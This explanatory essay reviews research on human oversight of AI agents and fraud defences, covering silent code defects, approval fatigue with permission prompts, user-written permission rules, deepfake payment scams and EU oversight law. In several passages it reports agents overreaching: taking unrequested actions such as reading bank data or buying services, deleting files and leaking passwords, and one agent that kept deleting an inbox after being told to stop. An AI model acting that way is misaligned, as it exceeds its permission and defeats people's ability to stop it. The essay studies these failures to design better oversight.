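Software tests give a plain pass or fail, but they may not solve the problem of people checking inattentively. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that people often took a pass as proof of more than the tests had covered.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some knew that they checked less once a system had done well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed their lapses only afterwards, for example when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

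The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the supplied tests did not catch in two, and had a visible failure that made the tests fail in two. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting their work, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

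Participants fixed the silent defects in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues give no percentage for visible failures but report that participants readily identified them, which is unsurprising because the failed tests came with a comment exposing the problem. The researchers also don't report how often participants wrongly suspected the correct code, so we can't tell how much of the result reflects skill at finding defects rather than general caution.

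The researchers designed the silent defects to pass the tests, so the tests could not expose them. At the start of a task, a solution had a two in three chance of being faulty. Passing the tests ruled out a visible failure but left correct code and silent defects equally likely, so the chance of a fault fell only to one in two.

Finding a silent defect usually took a test of the requirement the code violated. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

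Most participants did try to check. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their checks often could not have found the defect. The published counts show where the 43 unsuccessful attempts broke down:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
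| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can find mistakes, but the check is not independent, because an agent that misunderstood the refund rule could write a test that repeats the mistake.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioral oversight is the checking that others can observe, such as running extra tests. Effective oversight, in this experiment, meant finding and fixing the defect. Participants showed behavioral oversight in 92% of the silent-defect tasks and effective oversight in 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

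The time people spent was more informative. Successful attempts took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones, and participants spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how many prompts they sent or buttons they clicked could easily mistake this for idleness.

Seeing a failure seemed to help, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the possibility that the life-support students' protection wore off after a run of correct diagnoses.

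Participants also improved after seeing their results halfway through, fixing 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. One said that an unexpected failure "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The success rate would probably be different at work. Four of every six tasks contained a fault, far more than most reviewers would expect from a system they use every day. Reviewers could be less watchful when faults are rarer. On the other hand, one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

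### Stopping an agent without spotting the trap

People can also prevent harm without recognising what is wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 people completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, on eight others by watching recordings of it. They could skip a task to reject what the agent was doing.

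Tang and colleagues write that supervisors were less likely than people working alone to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. But their published percentages show supervisors doing better in only ten tasks. The two groups did equally well in four, where nobody fell for the manipulation, and supervisors did worse in two. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, supervisors answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone.

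The researchers attribute the better results to caution. Supervisors often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided traps they had not identified. People can likewise avoid clicking a phishing link without identifying the email as phishing.

The agent probably accounts for some of the improvement. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the traps by itself and paused to ask the user about the other five. The published avoidance rates for those 11 traps average 90% for people working alone and 98% for people supervising the agent, a difference that could simply reflect the agent's own choices. For the other five, the averages were 33% and 54%. The improvement was therefore larger where the agent left the decision to a person, but supervisors still fell for nearly half of those traps.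 Each published percentage comes from only about 11 people.

Stopping at the first surprise works only if something looks surprising. One website falsely implied that visitors needed an account, which many real websites require. Supervisors avoided this trap 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people working alone. Other supervisors looked only at what the agent had selected. One participant said of the products on a page, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

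The experiment also made caution look better than it would be in ordinary use. Every website contained a trap, so stopping the agent was never a mistake. On websites without traps, someone who stopped the agent at every surprise would interrupt a lot of useful work and might soon give up intervening.

### How approval becomes routine

Many agents ask people for permission before they act. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found these prompts in 15 of 21 agent products. They note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of them, and argue that users become "OK-button machines". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

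Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. A better measure of how carefully people review commands is how often they block the dangerous ones.

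In a test by Anthropic, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the technology site Hyrax. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Software that screened the same commands blocked 89%. Anthropic was arguing for its own screening software, but the difference between people and software is large.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, but it could have happened in two ways. People may have stopped reading the commands and so missed more of the dangerous ones, or they may still have noticed that some looked odd but needed stronger evidence before interrupting the work. To know which happened, one would need to know whether people also rejected fewer safe commands as the session went on, and whether they had doubts about the dangerous ones they approved.

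Claude Code users reject plans more often than single commands. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan may be easier to judge than a command because it explains what the agent is trying to do. People may also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the approach, so the rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing.

Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help if it leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deleted documents and leaked passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt may show a routine command to run a setup script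 but not the harmful instructions inside it. Someone who approves it has not ignored a doubt, because nothing on the screen looked wrong.

People also have less reason to read approval prompts that are uninformative. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, worth 50 cents, and one command in 1,000 would do $2,000 of damage. The expected damage is $2 per command, so reading is worthwhile if the prompt reveals every dangerous command. If the prompt reveals only one in ten, reading it prevents 20 cents of damage for 50 cents of time, and the user's choice to approve without reading is easier to defend than the company's design of the prompt.

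Still, clearer prompts and shorter sessions do not guarantee good decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited Americans who did not work in the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of the agent's 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants approved these in 96 of 238 cases (40%).

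One action accounts for much of that figure. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found helpful. Without that action, participants approved 32% of the overreach. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what participants wanted, so some of the other approvals may also have been deliberate.

Participants could distinguish overreach from actions the task required fairly well, but they leaned toward approval. They refused about 60% of the overreach and only 6% of the required actions, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.7. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have refused about 82% of the overreach but also 18% of the required actions. This is the reverse of Canfield's phishing experiment, in which people were more cautious in their actions than in their judgments.

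Fatigue is not an obvious explanation, because 18 prompts took participants less than two and a half minutes. In another group, a model approved eight of the required actions automatically, leaving ten prompts. These participants approved 46% of the overreach, so having fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Perhaps both groups were too fresh for the number to matter. Participants in every group said they felt highly in control. (Yan also tested permission rules written in advance.)

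In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

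About 63% of the 115 people who answered an earlier question in the survey sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. But the survey did not connect particular doubts with particular decisions, so these answers could also come from someone who distrusts an agent in general, stops it once a month and approves every command they doubt in between.

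### Missed faults and ignored doubts

The table sorts the failures by whether the person had recognised the fault. It counts all the overreach that Yan's participants approved, although some participants may have wanted it.

| Study | Faults let through | Not recognised | Recognised | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 43 | 39 | 4 | 0 |
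| Yan, approving every action | 96 | – | – | 96 |
| Anthropic's test, as reported by Hyrax | 910 | – | – | 910 |

Even the five failures in the "recognised" column may not be cases of ignored doubts. The four programmers who recognised a defect but didn't fix it may have tried and lacked the skill. The life-support student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but may have thought there was a good reason for the discrepancy. Conversely, some people in the "not recognised" column may have vaguely suspected a fault without recognising it.

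The first two studies also removed many of the reasons a reviewer might have for keeping quiet. Participants worked alone, could reject the machine's output without asking anyone, and did not have to explain a delay to a manager. The results are good evidence that people miss faults even when they are free to object. But they are of little use for predicting whether a junior employee would speak up if they suspected a fault an hour before a release and weren't sure who could postpone it.

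The studies of permission prompts are closer to everyday work but did not record what people believed when they clicked. Researchers could mix a few harmful actions with many safe ones and ask reviewers to rate how likely each action was to cause harm just before deciding whether to approve it. The ratings would show how many of the harmful actions that reviewers approved had looked risky to them.

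## Oversight designs that turn a doubt into a check

An organisation can protect itself without knowing whether its staff miss problems or ignore their doubts. If every large payment requires a call to a known number, the call happens even when the employee sees nothing wrong. Other designs still depend on someone having a doubt, but make that doubt easier to act on.

| Design | Step it repairs | How it can still fail |
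|---|---|---|
| Compulsory callback | Noticing and suspecting, since it needs neither | Staff skip the call or use a number from the request |
| Second approver | Noticing | The second person relies on the first |
| Warning | Suspecting | People ignore or override it |
| Shared-knowledge question | Checking | The impostor knows the answer, or nobody thinks to ask |
| Delay | Checking | Nobody uses the extra time |
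| Pause without giving reasons | Refusing | Nobody has a doubt |

### Checks that do not wait for a doubt

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) calls an independent check "out-of-band" verification, a term from security. An impostor would have to control a second channel, as well as the one used for the request, to get past it.

A compulsory callback can stop a fraud that nobody has noticed or suspected. It only requires that staff make the call and that the call exposes the fraud. If staff make the call for about 90% of the payments that the rule covers, and a call exposes 95% of frauds, the rule stops about 86% of the frauds among those payments.

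If calls are compulsory only above HK$10 million, fraudsters could split a sum like the HK$200 million that Arup lost into 21 payments of about HK$9.5 million, so the limit should apply to the running total sent to a new payee. The rule should also bind the chief executive, because if senior people can waive it, so can a fraudster who impersonates one of them.

Ashraf predicts that as callbacks spread, more fraudsters will intercept them and answer in a cloned voice, though he has not yet tested this. An in-person meeting would be harder to intercept. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a case in Japan where a job applicant suspected of using a deepfake withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person. Later checks linked the applicant's documents to a real executive.

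A second approver helps most when the two people judge separately. Suppose each catches 60% of faults. If they work independently, together they catch 84%. If the second person mostly trusts the first, and catches only 20% of what the first missed, the total is 68%. Hiding the first decision from the second approver would help keep the judgments separate. Giving them different information would also help, because two people who watch the same deepfake may both believe it. At Arup, a second approver would have helped little if the fraudsters had invited that person to the video call too.

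Two approvers also block more genuine requests. If each wrongly rejects 5%, two independent approvers reject nearly 10% between them.

### One question at Ferrari

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for discretion. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the messages came from an unfamiliar number and that the profile picture was not Vigna's usual one.

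The executive then received a phone call in a voice that convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller gave an innocent explanation for using another number, saying the matter was confidential. He wanted help with a currency transaction for a deal that might face difficulties involving China. The executive became suspicious, and more so when he heard slightly mechanical intonations.

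"Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," he said, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly. Ferrari lost nothing and opened an internal investigation.

The question worked because the impostor didn't have the information, although it was not an independent check, since he controlled the call. Suppose an impostor would guess or know the title 2% of the time, and the real Vigna would forget it 10% of the time. A wrong answer would then multiply the odds of fraud by 0.98/0.10, or about 10. One good question can be far more informative than careful listening. In the experiment by Lavan and colleagues, a listener's doubt about a voice multiplied the odds of a clone by only 1.1.

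But the question has to be one that an impostor is unlikely to be able to answer. A fraudster who had broken into Vigna's email might have found the book there, and one who had studied his public interviews might know his favourite authors. A recent detail from a private conversation is safer than a birthday or a fixed password that many people know.

Ferrari also relied on one person to become suspicious and think of a question while someone who sounded like his boss waited. He apologised before asking it. If a company required such a question on every call about a confidential payment, a less confident employee could ask it too. The published account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and one success is not enough to estimate how often employees would manage the same thing.

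### Making it cheap to pause

An employee who fears annoying a manager may act on a doubt if she can pause a payment without explaining why. The employee in the earlier example, who feared losing $500 in goodwill, would question an order only if she thought the chance of fraud was above 10%. If she expected to lose only $25 in goodwill by pausing the payment without explanation, her threshold would fall to 0.5%, which is still ten times her employer's.

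The pause should pass the decision to someone else. If the same employee has to decide again an hour later, with no new information and a manager asking what happened, she may release the payment. A finance team could instead give a colleague an hour to verify the request and then release or cancel the payment. None of the experiments described here compared pauses that require a justification with pauses that don't, so the size of the benefit from not requiring one is unknown.

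With AI agents, a pause has to work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only text for the agent to interpret. A reliable stop control would cut off the agent's access to the inbox.

A delay helps only if someone uses it to check, and the Arup worker did not check between payments. A bank or payment system could use the delay to alert someone the fraudster has not contacted. For example, it could notify the real chief financial officer whenever the firm adds a new payee.

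For reversible actions by an AI agent, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo the action. Either saves the user a click on every harmless action. A countdown would be a poor safeguard for an irreversible action, because a user who is away from the screen approves it by doing nothing. Permanent deletions and large transfers should wait until a person confirms them.

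Holding a payment costs money even when nothing is wrong. Suppose each hold costs $5 in staff time and late deliveries. A firm that holds its 10,000 largest payments each year then spends $50,000 a year. If the holds prevent a $1 million fraud that would otherwise have a 10% chance of happening each year, they save an average of $100,000 a year. Holding another 100,000 small payments would cost $500,000 and might save very little.

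### What happens when banks intervene

A simulated bank app offers the strongest experimental evidence that making it easier to stop can prevent fraud. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) analysed data from 8,958 UK adults. Each participant handled three payment requests, for a kitchen invoice, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill, one of which was fraudulent. The researchers rewarded participants both for making the genuine payments and for avoiding the fraud.

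Some participants saw extra warnings about how much they could lose and how other people behaved. These warnings reduced the share who fell for the fraud by 18%, but had no significant effect when the fraud came third. Other versions of the app added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. The buttons, combined with warnings that appeared mainly on risky payments, reduced successful fraud by 81%. The combined effect did not fade with repetition, and the reduction reached 94% when the fraud came third.

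A cancel button gives no information about whether a seller is honest, so its success suggests that some participants already had doubts and needed an easy way to act on them. This is some of the better evidence that people comply despite their doubts. However, a button for calling the bank may itself make people think of fraud. The 81% figure also includes the effect of the warnings, and for some participants the app never misjudged which payments were risky, which no real bank could match.

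The participants also had no fraudster coaching them, as real customers often do, by phone or message. According to the ABA Banking Journal, American banks told the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that customers often ignore warnings "until it is too late".

From December 2023, the British bank Santander asked customers paying for something on Facebook Marketplace whether they had seen the item in person, and stopped the payment if they said no. In just over five months, it initially blocked about 9,850 customers. Of these, 1,899 gave up, but 7,950 (81%) changed their answer and paid, according to Santander's *Over 1,800 customers saved from potential Facebook Marketplace scams*.

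The question identified riskier purchases. About 3% of customers who changed their answer were scammed (Santander gives both 240 and 263 as the number), compared with about 0.5% of those who said from the start that they had seen the item. But the block relied on customers telling the truth, and a scammer can easily tell a buyer what to say. Some customers who changed their answer may also have gone to see the item and then answered honestly.

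Santander's block probably stopped far fewer scams than its figure of more than 1,800 customers "saved from potential" scams suggests. If those who gave up faced the same 3% risk as those who changed their answer, the block prevented about 60 scams and interrupted more than 1,800 genuine purchases. The number prevented could be higher, since people who gave up may have had better reasons to worry.

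*Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025), from the Australian bank NAB, reports that customers who saw alerts abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million in two months. This total also calls for caution, because it includes any genuine payments that the alerts discouraged and any that customers later made another way.

Evidence on delays is thinner still. In a survey by the fraud-prevention company Tunic Pay and the pollster Opinium, 75% of UK adults thought that holding payments for up to 72 hours was ineffective against fraud, The Paypers reported. The survey measured opinion, and delays may work better or worse than people think.

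Bank tellers can intervene without waiting for the customer to have a doubt. BankSafe, a course created by AARP, an American organisation for older people, teaches bank staff to recognise and prevent financial exploitation. AARP tried it in 2018 with 1,816 employees from 82 banks and credit unions, and Virginia Tech compared trained employees with an untrained control group for six months. According to Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019), trained employees reported exploitation at four times the rate of untrained ones and saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70.

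A few large cases can dominate averages like these. In a group of 900 employees, one prevented loss of $100,000 adds about $110 to the average, more than the control group's entire average. AARP also had an interest in seeing its own course succeed. Still, the result is much better than those of the phishing trials, plausibly because the fraudster is usually not talking to the teller and because asking a customer about an unusual withdrawal is part of a teller's job.

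### Permission rules written by users

People who supervise AI agents could also make some decisions before any request arrives. In an August 2026 experiment with a simulated day, Yan tested whether doing so protects them better than approving each action.

One group approved every action, and an AI model screened a second group's prompts first. A third group wrote permission rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

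| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

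The agent completed most of the required work in all three groups. The completion rate was 94.1% when users approved every action and 96.9% with automated review. Among the participants recruited before Yan added more people to the rules group, completion with rules was 3.8 points higher than with approval of every action and 0.7 points higher than with automated review. The rules did not reliably save time, since the 13-second difference from approving every action could easily be due to chance.

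The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those, or two-thirds. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Some of that high approval rate comes from selection. People who chose "never" for private information, for example, did not see prompts about it, so the prompts went to people who were already more permissive. But selection cannot explain the whole difference. Among all 35 people in the rules group, including those whose rules blocked or automatically allowed it, the agent read private messages for 19 (54%), compared with 35% of those who had to approve each action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment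 did not test this.

People also departed from their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an agent to handle examples of each kind of action. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts involving overreach that they had earlier said the agent should never do. Saying "never" beforehand is different from suspecting a particular action, but the result shows that people may not always act on an earlier objection when asked for approval.

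The automated reviewer had flagged all seven overreach actions to its users, so the ones that went through in that group did so because a person approved them. Blocking everything the system flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 required actions and cut completion to 73%. A better design might block the flagged actions with the worst consequences and ask users about the rest.

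"Never" rules work best for actions that no legitimate task requires. In Yan's simulation, banning access to private information would have stopped two kinds of overreach without blocking any required action. Participants could not know this in advance, and only ten of 35 chose the ban. An interface could preview which actions a rule would block, or suggest a narrower rule after the user makes the same choice several times.

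### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

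Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Dissanayake's interviews with AI users showed that awareness offers limited protection. The power to override the system is more useful, but it helps only overseers who have noticed a problem.

The law requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Users of such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Their judgments should therefore be more independent than those of an approver who merely countersigns a colleague's decision. The accompanying recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator.

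EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can have severe consequences, such as an arrest.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

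*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether overseers press it in time.

### Measuring whether a design prevents harm

Ho, Khushu and Raza propose measures for such experiments that cover the whole interaction, from the first contact to the victim's decision. They argue that a deepfake detector's accuracy does not show whether it prevents fraud, since a correct warning may come too late or fail to change the victim's mind.

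The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks that end without the harmful action. The benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary interruption. Designers need both figures because a system that blocks everything prevents every attack but also stops every legitimate interaction.

Some attacks would have failed anyway, so evaluators also need a control group without the defense. If 90% of attacks fail with the defense and 40% fail without it, the defense has raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points. Santander's figures include no control group, and some of the 1,899 customers who gave up might have backed out without being blocked.

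The fourth measure is the time left before the decision:

decision margin = time of the decision − time of the intervention

A warning's margin is how long before a payment it appears, so a warning that appears two minutes after the payment has a margin of minus two minutes. When a victim pays in stages, each payment has its own margin. A callback after Arup's first transfer would have come too late to stop that payment but in time to stop the other 14.

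Even a very good defense raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. In an example from Ho, Khushu and Raza, a company has 100,000 interactions, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its defense prevents 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions pass:

- Attacks stopped: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless interactions interrupted: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Precision, the share of interventions that stop a real attack: 90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

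The company interrupts about 11 harmless interactions for every attack it stops. The same defense would have a precision of 47.6% if 1% of interactions were attacks, and 0.9% if 0.01% were. The company can raise precision by intervening only at important moments, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a greater share of cases.

Whether 8.3% is good enough depends on what each intervention costs. Suppose each attack would steal $10,000, so the defense saves $900,000. If each intervention is a $20 phone call, the 1,089 calls cost about $21,800, far less than the defense saves. If each intervention instead freezes an account and costs a legitimate customer $1,000, the 999 false alarms cost $999,000, which is more than the defense saves.

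Ho, Khushu and Raza present a framework without experimental data, but its measures can be applied roughly to Santander's block. If we again assume that customers who gave up had the same risk of being scammed as those who changed their answer, the block prevented about 60 of 500 scams, or 12%. Its benign pass-through rate was about 79% if every initial block counts as an interruption, or 96% if only abandoned purchases count. An evaluator should choose between these definitions before seeing the results.

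### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The attack prevention rate shows how often a design works but not why it fails. An organisation can find out more by planting faults in its reviewers' ordinary work and recording four things separately:

- **Noticing:** whether the reviewer marked something as unusual, or could describe it when questioned straight afterwards.
- **Suspicion:** how likely the reviewer thought a fault was, recorded before the decision.
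- **Checking:** what the reviewer did to find out, such as calling a known number or running a test that could expose the fault.
- **Action:** whether the reviewer approved, paused, refused or reported the item.

In this invented example, two teams each review 100 planted faults and stop 30:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed something unusual | 40 | 90 |
| Suspected a fault | 35 | 80 |
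| Checked | 33 | 32 |
| Stopped the fault | 30 | 30 |

Team A rarely notices the faults, so it might need clearer displays or fewer items to review. Team B notices most of them but checks fewer than half of those it suspects, so more training in spotting faults would do little. Its manager should find out whether checking takes too long or annoys someone.

The drill should include items that look unusual but have no faults, to measure false alarms. The organisation should ask for suspicion ratings on only a random sample of items, since the question can itself prompt suspicion. The drill also needs enough planted faults to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%.

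Planted faults must be harmless even if everyone approves them, so a payment system should cancel a fake transfer automatically after recording the decision. Staff should know that drills take place and that managers will not punish them for mistakes. Otherwise they may report suspicions they never had or keep real ones to themselves.

Organisations can keep similar records of real incidents. Ashraf's scheme for classifying frauds records whether the victim tried to verify the request and why any attempt failed. It distinguishes victims who never made an independent check from those whose callback reached an impostor. The first case calls for an easier or compulsory check, and the second for a more secure channel.

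Drills can also reveal when a compulsory check has become routine. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, an employee may make hundreds of callbacks without finding anything, and might start ticking the box without calling. The payment system could prevent this by requiring a code that only the person called can see. Planting one fake request in every 100 would make suspicious payments about 11 times as common, giving staff more reason to stay alert, but they would spend time investigating ten planted requests for every real fraud.
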